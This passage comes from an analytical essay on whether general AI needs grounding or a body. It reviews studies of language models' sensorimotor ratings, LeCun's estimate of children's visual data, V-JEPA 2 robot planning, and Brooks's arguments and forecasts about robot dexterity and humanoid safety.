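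People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues compared each model's ratings with those of individual people. The table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence that a model's ratings agreed less with a person's than two people's ratings agreed with each other.

| Kind of feature | Number of features | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
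| Senses | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A further test compared words on several features at once. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people place pasta closer to noodles because they also consider how it looks and tastes. The models' arrangement of words again resembled people's most closely for features not tied to a sense. The resemblance was weakest for movement in the OpenAI models, and about equally weak for movement and the senses in the Google models.

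The results support the idea that text teaches less about sensing and moving than about other things. But GPT-4 produced all six matches in the lower two rows of the table, so the size of the gap depended heavily on the model. Xu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the weak results on movement. Writers may seldom describe movements, so the problem would be a shortage of data, or knowledge of movement may depend on moving, so the problem would be a limit of language itself.

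*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* notes that the models' weak sensory ratings are consistent with the hypothesis that a lack of grounding limits their grasp of concrete words. If so, we would expect a model to do worse with "hammer" than with "justice". Xu and colleagues found no such relationship overall. On sensory ratings, the models may even have agreed with people more about concrete words.

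The effect of images is also uncertain. GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from pictures as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved more on GPT-3.5 for features more closely related to vision. How closely a feature was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across features, and for 26% when they compared Gemini with PaLM. But the newer models also differed from the older ones in ways that the companies did not disclose. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performs about as well as GPT-4. Better training on text may therefore explain some of the improvement that seems to come from images.

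In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory information language already contains. If it contains a lot, there is no sharp line between what a model learns from words and what a person learns from the senses.

### Training on ratings and listing associations

A model that gives poor ratings may still have the relevant knowledge. It may have learned that people experience roses partly by smell, but not whether that calls for a three or a four. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 English words. They then compared the model's arrangement of another 1,572 words with people's, using the same kind of test as the pasta example. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72,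 although the model received no new pictures, sounds or other sensory data.

Training on Dutch ratings also raised the correlation for English words, to 0.58. Results for movement improved too, from about 0.11 to 0.35, even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. Human ratings are themselves a product of bodily experience, but to use them for a new word, the model had to relate that word to the rated words in its training set, and it could have learned how to do this from text.

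However, the model's ratings hardly improved when Wu and colleagues trained it on questions and answers about the same kind of knowledge, and on five of the 11 features they were no better than before. The successful training may therefore have taught the model to produce human-like ratings without giving it a broader understanding of sensation.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a rating task and a freer task. In the rating task, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, including colour, taste, emotion and movement. Larger models did better, and the best reached an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's ratings. Two groups of people would reach about 0.89 with each other.

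In the freer task, the models listed associations with abstract words. A person given "art" might list a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into categories, such as senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and verbal associations, then compared the categories that models and people used for the same words. The best correlation between a model and people was about 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, and their answers were much more like one another's than like people's. Larger models did not reliably match people better.

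The human answers in that comparison came from a German study, while the models saw English translations, which could have lowered their scores. But a second word list that needed no translation gave nearly the same result, 0.33 against 0.91, so the gap is probably real, though it concerns what models mention unprompted rather than what they can report when asked. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside Google's Gemma models that correspond to categories such as the senses and social life. Strengthening these features made the models give more answers in those categories, so at least some of the information was present.

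### Reasoning about space

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a simple formula could recover a place's approximate latitude and longitude from the internal activity of Meta's Llama 2 models as they processed its name. The models had learned a rough map of the world from text, but knowing where cities are is not much help in moving around a room.

*Thinking in Space*, a benchmark from December 2024, tests how well models can answer questions about sizes, distances, directions and routes after watching videos of rooms. The best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 45%, and people scored about 79%. Asking models to reason step by step in words didn't help overall, but having them sketch a map of the room first improved their judgements of distance.

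These models are nearly two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do, but the type of failure is still informative. Gemini had learned from images and video and could usually identify the objects in a room, yet it often misjudged where they were relative to one another. More pictures alone might not have fixed this, because the model was failing to use the visual information it received. The models in Qian and colleagues' tests of improvised tool use had a similar weakness, which training reduced.

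### Spiegel's case against joining modalities

A modality is a type of input or output, such as text, images or movement. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, argues that developers will not reach AGI in the near term by combining models of separate modalities. To count as AGI in his view, a system must be able to solve physical problems, such as repairing a car, untying a knot and preparing food.

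In Spiegel's example, people know that a fridge cannot be inside an apple because they know how big both are. A model could get the same answer from a special grammar rule that allows "the apple is in the fridge" but not the reverse. Spiegel suspects that language models have learned an enormous number of such rules about symbols, and that their skill with words therefore reveals little about their understanding of the world.

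But rules of that kind are an inefficient way to store the knowledge. Ten thousand nouns for objects form about 100 million ordered pairs, and each pair would need its own rule. Storing a rough size for each noun takes only 10,000 numbers and also works for pairs that never appear together in the training text. Spiegel himself says that training favours whatever is easiest to learn, which here would be the sizes. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4's size ratings agreed with individual people's ratings at least as well as people's ratings agreed with each other.

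Experiments with the board game Othello provide evidence on both sides. Researchers trained a model on lists of legal moves and could then read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. Spiegel replies that a list of moves fully determines the state of an Othello board, while no description can do the same for a kitchen. He also cites an analysis that found the model relying on shortcuts that often work but do not hold in every game, such as treating one square as empty if its name had not appeared before another's.

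In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on both Othello moves and pictures of the board. It predicted moves better than models trained on a single modality, and irrelevant changes to the input disturbed its internal representations less. This supports Spiegel's view that text alone can leave a model with fragile knowledge, and suggests that adding a modality can help, at least in a game where the picture shows everything that matters.

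Spiegel has two further objections to the way developers join modalities. The first is that matching items one to one loses information, because a picture can have many correct captions and an instruction such as "clear the table" can lead to many different movements. Newer systems do this less strictly, but he also thinks that separately trained parts still give the same thing inconsistent meanings. He recommends one system for perceiving text, images and video, and another for writing, moving and handling objects. These objections are to a particular design, so they delay AGI only for as long as developers keep using it.

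He also objects that models copy concepts people have already formed instead of learning to form their own. This limitation would affect office work too, since a scientist sometimes needs an idea nobody has written about. The new mathematical proofs of 2026 count against the strongest version of the claim, though a proof can be new without introducing a new concept.

The physical part of Spiegel's argument depends on his definition of AGI. If AGI must untie knots, it needs some way to handle rope, and he is right that developers have far less data on physical action than on language. The argument is much weaker against a system that only has to do office work.

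### Three definitions of what intelligence needs

Ma and Narayanan also rely on a definition when they conclude that intelligence needs grounding but not a body. They consider their four properties in turn:

- Motivation requires an agent to rank some states of the world above others, and something outside the symbols must supply the ranking.
- Prediction needs no grounding, because language models already predict text well.
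- Understanding causes requires acting and observing what changes, which a program can do in any digital environment with consistent rules.
- Learning from experience requires a way to value outcomes and a way to find better ones. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go had both.

Although none of the four properties includes a body, the argument isn't circular, because Ma and Narayanan still have to show that a program without a body can have each one. Their examples provide much of the evidence needed. They concede that physical intuition, a sense of how physical things behave, may require a body. But their definition excludes it from the requirements for intelligence in advance, because an agent can pursue goals in a digital environment without it. If physical intuition were a fifth property, their argument would be incomplete, and the answer would depend on evidence such as the tests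 with videos of rooms.

They also treat setting one's own goals as a human property rather than a requirement of intelligence. Roli and colleagues list it among the abilities that make up general intelligence, and they reach the opposite conclusion about machines. Neither list can settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether goal-setting belongs on it. The AGI scale by Hendrycks and colleagues is a fairer test here, because it requires a system to know what happens to a falling bottle but not how to catch one.

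Ma and Narayanan's definition of grounding is also easy to satisfy. One of their examples is training in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. ChatGPT has had such training since its release in 2022. Since existing chatbots already meet the requirement at least partly, it gives little reason to expect a long delay.

*NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of a workshop in August 2025, hypothesises that general intelligence requires embodiment. But it counts simulated systems as embodied if they sense and act on their surroundings, have a body with physical limits and keep an identity over time. A character in a realistic simulation could qualify. Ma and Narayanan would class the same character as a digital agent, because they reserve "embodiment" for a presence in the physical world. The two papers therefore disagree less than their opposing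 conclusions suggest.

According to the workshop report, intelligent embodied agents are likely to need rapid adaptation, learning and memory, and the ability to reorganise how they control themselves. Language models are weak at some of these, especially long-term memory. But a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to store what it learns, so poor memory is not evidence that a body is what language models are missing.

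*What General Intelligence Requires* (July 2026), by an attorney in New Delhi, proposes 23 constraints on general intelligence and is not a systematic review of the evidence. It rejects the strong claim that AGI needs a body but defends a moderate one, that bodily experience provides mental structures that training on language cannot. This position is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of embodiment on the list, because the paper's own rules admit a constraint only if every general intelligence would need it.

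The moderate claim also needs an example of a task that a system fails because it lacks these structures. The paper points out that models that control robots usually learn language before movement, the reverse of how children develop. This is fair, but the order matters only if it affects what the finished system can do. The author is not optimistic about AGI either, and argues that larger models alone will not produce it.

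### Sensory knowledge and general ability

Someone can lack sensory knowledge without lacking general ability. The blind adults in Kim's study knew fewer facts about colour than sighted people but reasoned about it equally well. Sensory data also does not guarantee general ability, as when a model trained on video misjudges the distance between two chairs. If thinking depended on a humanlike store of bodily associations, models should have come to resemble people more as they became more capable, but they did not in the free-listing task by Chlapanis and colleagues.

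Sensory gaps can still matter for some of the occupations that the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers. Someone who develops recipes for a food company, for example, needs to know what vinegar tastes like. A model can learn from cookbooks that vinegar balances sugar, but it cannot taste a new sauce to check. A cook with a heavy cold would ask a colleague to taste it, and an AI system could do the same or use a chemical sensor. Tasting might in any case count as one of the physical tasks that the definition leaves out.

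Xu and colleagues make the narrower claim that bodily experience may make learning more efficient. They cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3. A model can evidently learn a great deal about the world from text, but it needs far more words than any child hears.

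## How much a child learns from seeing and acting

Children hear far fewer words than a language model is trained on, but they also take in visual information. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that a small child takes in at least as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from text. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

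### LeCun's sum

LeCun made the comparison in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, a data scientist's blog post, copies out a version that shows each factor:

1. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds.
2. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries about 10 bytes a second. The two nerves together carry 20 million bytes a second.
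3. Multiplying the two gives 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.
4. A large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens, which are words or parts of words. At two bytes each, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes.

On these figures, the child has received more than 50 times as much data as the model, although a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the model's training text.

LeCun has since used very different numbers. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes a version of his estimate with more text and a much lower data rate for the optic nerve.

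| | 2024 interview | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Waking hours | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve, bytes per second | 20 million | 1 million |
| Child's visual data, bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 5.8 × 10¹³, which LeCun rounds to 10¹⁴ |
| Model's text, bytes | 2 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ |
| Child's data divided by model's | 58 | 0.6 |

The ratio fell by a factor of 100, and the child's total is no longer the larger one. *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, published by The Next Web in July 2026, also gives the two totals as about equal.

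The revised rate is probably closer to the truth. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that an optic nerve could carry at most 100 million bits a second, or 25 million bytes a second for both eyes. This assumes a million fibres, each firing 50 times a second under strong stimulation and conveying about two bits per spike. LeCun's original rate was near that maximum. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues extrapolated from guinea pigs that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second under natural conditions. At that rate a four-year-old has received about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes through both eyes, close to LeCun's revised total for the text.

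### Redundancy and blindness

Much of the data the eyes send is repetitive. At LeCun's original rate, a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 72 billion bytes, but she learns almost nothing about the wall in the last 59 minutes. According to Le, LeCun replies that self-supervised learning needs this redundancy. In this training, a program hides part of its data, predicts the hidden part from the rest, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. The network would learn nothing from pure noise, because no part of the noise helps predict any other part.

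He is right that redundancy makes it possible to learn from video, but once a network can predict the repeated parts, more of them teach it little. A count of bytes therefore doesn't measure how much there is to learn.

Children born blind are harder for LeCun to explain. His calculation counts only data from the optic nerves, and these children receive little or no such data. Yet they learn to talk and reason, and as adults they can reason even about colour. Many start to reach for things and crawl later than sighted children, so sight seems to speed up some kinds of learning.

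LeCun could reply that blind children still hear, touch and move. The two auditory nerves have about 60,000 fibres in total. At 10 bytes a second each, these would carry about 3.5 × 10¹³ bytes in four years, which is more than his original figure for a model's training text, and touch would add to that. This is a fair defence of the claim that children need rich experience of some kind. But if a child can become generally intelligent without any of the data LeCun counted, intelligence does not require that data.

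### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, arrive at a far smaller number by measuring what people do with their input. A skilled typist produces two words a second, at about five letters each. Because English is so predictable, each letter carries only about one bit of information, which puts the typist's output at about 10 bits a second.

Finger speed does not seem to be the limit. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, players study the cube and then solve it without looking. Specifying one of the cube's possible arrangements takes 65 bits, and a record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, so he or she took in about 12 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's other examples range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to about 50 for recognising objects. The light-sensing cones in one eye can transmit more than a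 billion bits a second.

At 10 bits a second, a child would take in 72 million bytes while awake during the first four years of life. LeCun's original total is 16 million times larger. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed information at this rate for 100 years without sleeping would gain less than four gigabytes.

These totals are too low if people also learn from things they never use in a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the 10-bit rate counts only information that changes the outcome of the task. If a typist presses a key harder, that doesn't count, because the text stays the same. But a street she walks down without thinking about it might still change her brain.

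Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment on kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The lines they saw spanned about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 180, and the wiring of their visual cortex partly adapted. Even perfect adaptation would take only about two bits of information, log₂(180/40). But that covers a single statistic of what the kittens saw. Learning to tell a thousand faces apart, or how a blanket folds, must take far more than two bits, though nobody knows how much more. The amount of useful data in a childhood therefore lies in a range spanning seven powers of ten, which is too wide to support a forecast of AGI.

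### Words heard and words read

The comparison is more reliable for words, and it suggests that language models learn inefficiently, not that they lack data. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives a deliberately generous upper limit for a child's exposure of 100 words a minute, 12 hours a day, for four years, or 105 million words. The 10¹³ tokens LeCun cites for a language model's training data are about 7.5 × 10¹² words, or 70,000 times as many.

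LeCun would say that the child needs fewer words because she has already learned about the world by watching it. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tested part of this idea with recordings from a boy called Sam, who had worn a head-mounted camera at times between the ages of six months and 25 months. They used 61 hours of footage, about 1% of his waking life in that period, which gave them roughly 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. They trained a network to give similar internal codes to frames and utterances that occurred together, and different codes to those that did not.

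They then gave the network a word and four pictures taken from the same recordings. It chose the right picture 62% of the time across 22 words such as "ball" and "crib", where guessing would give 25%. A model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet scored only about five percentage points higher. When the pictures came from elsewhere and showed objects on a plain background, the network was right about 35% of the time.

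A general learning method can connect some words to things using a small fraction of one child's experience, without any built-in knowledge of language. This counts against the view that only a special human mechanism could learn such connections. But the words were mostly common nouns, people had transcribed the speech, and a two-year-old can do much more than match nouns to pictures.

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition since 2023, limits language models to at most 100 million words of training text. In the first year, the best entries did better on the competition's tests, which mainly covered grammar and short comprehension tasks, than models trained on trillions of words. Entrants could train their models on the same text repeatedly. In 2024 the organisers added a division with pictures, but no entry in it beat the organisers' baseline models. Entries that used more computation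 generally did better.

In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how to train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing. They estimated that, with 200 million tokens, combining larger networks, stronger safeguards against memorising the text, and several networks working together could match an ordinary training method that used about five times as much data. Developers can therefore use more computing to make up for some missing data. But a fivefold saving is small compared with a 70,000-fold gap, and none of these small models has nearly as much knowledge as a leading system. The gap in learning from scratch remains very large, although learning grammar takes much less text than the size of that gap suggests.

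### How V-JEPA 2 learns from video

LeCun proposes the world model as an alternative to the language model. He defines it as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state (Brown University, 2026). Such a system can plan by comparing the likely results of different actions.

Predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on details nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) converts video into a more abstract internal code and predicts in that code, which can leave out the leaves' movements and keep the path of a thrown ball.

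Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used the design in *V-JEPA 2*, while LeCun was still at Meta. They trained a network of a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on more than a million hours of internet video. The network learned by predicting the code for hidden parts of each clip. With a small extra network trained on labelled examples, it identified movements in one set of short clips with 77% accuracy. It was also better than earlier systems at anticipating what someone in a kitchen would do one second later.

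Video shows what happens next, but not what a particular movement command would cause. Animals seem to need both kinds of information. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein let one kitten walk around a striped drum while a harness carried a second kitten, so both saw much the same things. The kitten that walked learned to guide its paws by sight and to avoid a drop, but the carried kitten did so only after moving about freely for a couple of days.

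Assran and colleagues supplied the missing link with less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of how the arm had moved. The training data did not identify the tasks or indicate which attempts had succeeded. A second network learned to predict the code for the next frame from the current frame, the arm's position and its next movement. To control the arm, the program samples many possible movements and looks for those that minimise:

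error = |predicted code after the movements − code of a picture of the goal|

It carries out the first movement, looks again and makes a new plan. The researchers tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to copy demonstrations. Octo had trained on more than a million recorded robot movements and then on the full dataset from which the 62 hours came. The table averages 10 trials in each laboratory.

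| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The researchers also tested Cosmos, a video-generating world model trained on 20 million hours of video. It took four minutes to plan each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never managed to pick up and place an object. This result supports LeCun's view that a robot does not need to predict every detail.

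The tasks were simple, however, and for picking and placing, people gave the arm pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final one. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Errors accumulate when the model predicts many steps ahead, so it cannot yet plan a long job such as clearing a table.

V-JEPA 2 also provides evidence against LeCun's calculation. It trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, and still failed to grasp a box three times out of four. The hours are not equivalent, because its clips were short and grainy and it could not choose where to look. But if the amount of visual data were the main difference between machines and children, a model trained on this much more video should have performed better. Video is also easy to get. People upload more than 500 hours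 of it to YouTube every minute, so it takes about half an hour to add 16,000 hours, as many as a four-year-old has been awake. Even if machines need visual experience, that need may not cause much delay unless developers lack a method for learning from it.

### LeCun's company and his view of language models

LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is developing world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion. It also reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 strengthened the theory behind JEPA but found that current models are brittle. VentureBeat's *three ways ai is learning to understand the physical world* reports that AMI Labs has partnered with Nabla, a healthcare company.

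AMI Labs has not yet shown that world models can replace language models. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, who helped lead the V-JEPA 2 project and now works at AMI Labs, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). He would not discuss product plans. A company less than a year old is unlikely to have much to sell, so his silence is weak evidence about whether the approach will work.

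LeCun still holds this view. At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, he said that language models were very limited and not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He expects a different kind of technology to succeed.

LeCun's original inference, that nobody will reach human-level intelligence "by just training on text", may be true, but developers of the leading models already train them on images and sound, and have them practise tasks by trial and error. Assran and colleagues also connected a world model, V-JEPA 2, to a language model, and the combination answered questions about videos better than other systems of its size on several tests. If developers can add a world model to existing systems, AGI may not be far away even if LeCun is right about what is missing.

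### Kokotajlo's argument and progress since 2021

The argument from data efficiency, which Kokotajlo sketched in 2021 without endorsing, avoids the weaknesses of LeCun's calculation because it does not depend on how much data a nerve can carry. According to this argument, AI would have to learn about as efficiently as people to do jobs that supply little data, such as managing a corporation or designing a new chip, and such AI is unlikely to arrive soon.

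The claim about slow learning has held up if it refers to learning from scratch. Leading models still need trillions of words, and competitions that limit training text to roughly the amount a child encounters have not produced a small model with abilities comparable to theirs.

But a trained model, like a person starting a new job, does not learn from scratch, so the relevant measure is how much new data it needs for the job. In 2024 Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Google reported that the model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. The small model that Qian and colleagues trained on improvised tool use also improved a great deal after fewer than a thousand tasks. Extensive general training can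 evidently reduce the data a model needs for later tasks, and developers have to do that training only once.

Models can also learn from practice instead of examples. Developers train them on mathematics and programming by letting them attempt a problem many times and rewarding answers that a computer can verify. By 2026, models had improved rapidly in mathematics, where research-level examples are scarce but answers are often easy to check. This weakens the inference that scarce data makes humanlike learning efficiency necessary, at least for work that is easy to check.

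Kokotajlo's two examples seem to differ in how easily a model could learn them. Software can test many features of a chip design before anyone manufactures it, so a model can practise. No simulator can predict whether a merger will look wise in five years, and a company will probably attempt only a few. Firms also keep their negotiation records private, as psychotherapists do with records of their sessions.

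For such work a model would have to learn from its own experience, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. Copying the model might make up for slow learning. If 10,000 copies each worked for a year, they would gather 10,000 years of experience, and training could in principle combine it all. Even a system that learned a hundred times less efficiently than a person could then learn as much as a person would in a century on the job. But customers would have to let the developer use their records, and it would still take time to find out which decisions had been good.

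## Robot hands and physical work

Skilled handwork leaves much less data that a model could learn from than a manager's decisions, which at least leave emails and accounts, because nobody records what the worker's fingers feel. In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the companies now building humanoid robots will fail because they lack this information.

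Companies such as Figure and Tesla want a roughly human-shaped machine that can take over manual jobs without changing the workplace. Its hands must be about as good as a person's to do this. Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect such a machine within decades. He knows the business well, since one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes and another sold thousands of upper-body humanoids, many to factories. He also has a stake in the answer, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

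### Touch in the human hand

The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that move together and apart, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks reports that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. The four types of receptor differ in how quickly they adapt to steady pressure and how large an area each one covers. Some nerve endings detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons register stretch and force.

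Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to pick up a match, gives up on one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn the next one the right way round. She eventually lights it, but takes four times as long.

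The films show how much a person who learned with touch depends on it, but as one of Brooks's readers pointed out, a machine may not have to learn the same way. A program trained from the start on other signals might find other cues. Brooks replied that he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras, not against using other sensors.

Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that she moves very differently from other people and could not do many factory jobs, which involve finding and handling things that workers cannot see. This is a fair reply to companies that promise a replacement for every manual worker. But law clerks do desk work, so the example suggests that general intelligence in the Forecasting Research Institute's sense doesn't require touch.

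### What a video leaves out

Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a plan to train robots on first-person video of people at home. Tesla has had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up. Such videos show where the fingers go but not how hard they press. A video of someone picking up an egg could look much like one of someone picking up a painted stone, although the forces are very different.

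Networks that learn from large amounts of data have transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. Brooks makes a more general argument about them, which is that in each case engineers first put the data into a suitable form, using methods developed to send sounds, pictures or words to other people. Speech systems, for example, cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and separate its frequencies, drawing on what telephone engineers had learned about which parts of the signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record a touch, store it and play it back.

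Three successes with careful preparation do not prove that preparation is essential. Later image networks dropped much of the built-in structure that Brooks credits and still did well when developers trained them on enough pictures. More data can therefore replace some engineering, but it cannot supply a type of measurement that nobody took. For example, films of eggs contain no direct record of pressure, however many are collected.

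One reader compared his argument with the old view that a machine could never master language without access to the things words refer to. Language models did master it, so perhaps robots could become dexterous from video alone. The cases differ because a language model both learns from and produces text, whereas a robot trained on video must produce forces that the video doesn't record. It could infer some of them, for instance from how far a cushion sinks, and correct its guesses through practice.

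Brooks also thinks the companies are training their robots to learn the wrong thing. The robots usually learn a policy, a rule that turns current sensor readings into the next movement. He suspects that people instead follow a plan and adjust it by touch as they go. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) connects this to a distinction from his early work. A robot is situated if its surroundings directly affect what it does, and embodied if its body's physical interactions feed back to its sensors. A talking robot face that responds to people is situated but hardly embodied. He argues that current training treats robots like characters in a video game, ignoring the forces and inertia that real work involves.

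Some developers have started to collect touch data. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later model that receives data from touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms, so the criticism that the company's robots rely on ordinary vision no longer fully applies. Researchers at MIT have attached a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's movements, and their touch sensors record each contact. This produces the kind of data Brooks wants, but a person has to wear the glove for every hour of data recorded.

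### The danger of a falling robot

Legs raise a separate safety problem. Most humanoids stay upright by driving powerful motors hard whenever they begin to tip. If the robot falls anyway, its legs can swing freely with that energy and injure anyone nearby.

Doubling every dimension of a humanoid robot multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks calculates that the same movements then take eight times the energy. A fall probably releases 16 times as much energy, because the centre of mass also starts twice as high. People who feel safe beside a small humanoid assume that a larger one will be similar, but Brooks advises them to stay at least three metres from a full-sized robot while it walks.

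The usual safety measure for industrial robots, a red button that cuts the power, doesn't work either, because a balancing robot without power may topple onto whoever pressed the button. Several companies now make lighter humanoids, which are less dangerous but too weak to support an elderly person getting out of bed. A commenter who seemed to speak for the manufacturer Agility Robotics told Brooks that a robot safe enough to work beside people in industry was about 24 months away, which would be late 2027, but Brooks was sceptical.

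A wheeled robot avoids most of this danger but cannot climb stairs. Brooks expects many future humanoids to have wheels, so the danger is a stronger argument against legs than against robots that do physical work.

### Brooks's record as a forecaster

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a set of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. The table lists some of his predictions about robots and AI, with his assessments from the January 2026 scorecard and a July 2026 revision (Brooks, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

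| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 at the earliest, and by 2040 | Jointed hands have improved very slowly, suction grippers much faster |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 at the earliest | None by July |
| The same robot as an expensive product | 2030 at the earliest | In doubt |
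| Robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | 2028 at the earliest | Much later than 2028 |
| Robot that carries parcels from a van into a house, in regular use | 2028 at the earliest | A lot later than 2028 |
| Conversational agent with long-term context, in regular use | 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 at the earliest | Still open |

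Brooks thinks his predictions have held up well but were a little too optimistic overall. He expected the next big idea in AI to emerge between 2023 and 2027, from work that someone had already published. That was right, but he admits he had no idea it would be language models. He also failed to foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket. Total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, which he calculates as growth of 38% a year.

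Brooks's record is less impressive than it looks, because most of these predictions give only the earliest year something could happen. A prediction of "2028 at the earliest" for robots that help people out of bed will count as correct even if they take until 2060. Brooks acknowledges this about two of his Mars predictions, which he now considers wildly optimistic but expects to mark as "not wrong". His record is good evidence that the boldest promises about robots were false, but weaker evidence about when robots will succeed.

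In 2025 Brooks added five predictions for the period up to 1 January 2036 in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. He predicts that robot hands in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond that date, and that walking humanoids will stay unsafe to be near unless someone invents new mechanical systems. He also expects successful language models to be able to explain which data led to an answer, and to have other software limiting what they can do.

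The prediction about hands will be hard to score. Brooks doesn't say how good robot hands must be to stop being "pathetic", and he says they could improve markedly and still be so. He also goes too far in the January scorecard when he claims that the humanoid companies' robots had not demonstrated any practical work. By then, one of Figure's robots had spent ten months moving parts in a BMW factory.

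### Chores in unfamiliar homes

Some developers disagree with Brooks about the main obstacle. Physical Intelligence's announcement of its robot model *π0.5* (2025) says that the biggest challenge is generalization, the ability to do even a simple task in a new place or with new objects. The accompanying paper, *π0.5* (2025), reports that a robot cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, on jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes. The training data included about 400 hours of household work by similar robots in about 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web.

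The company's later model combines a network that understands pictures and language with a smaller one that produces movements. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues trained it on failures and clumsy attempts as well as good demonstrations. Such a mixture would normally teach a robot to perform somewhere between the good and bad attempts. They avoided this by labelling each recording with its speed, its quality on a scale of one to five, and any mistakes. When the robot works, it is asked for a fast, high-quality performance. A second model can also generate pictures of what the scene should look like a few moments later.

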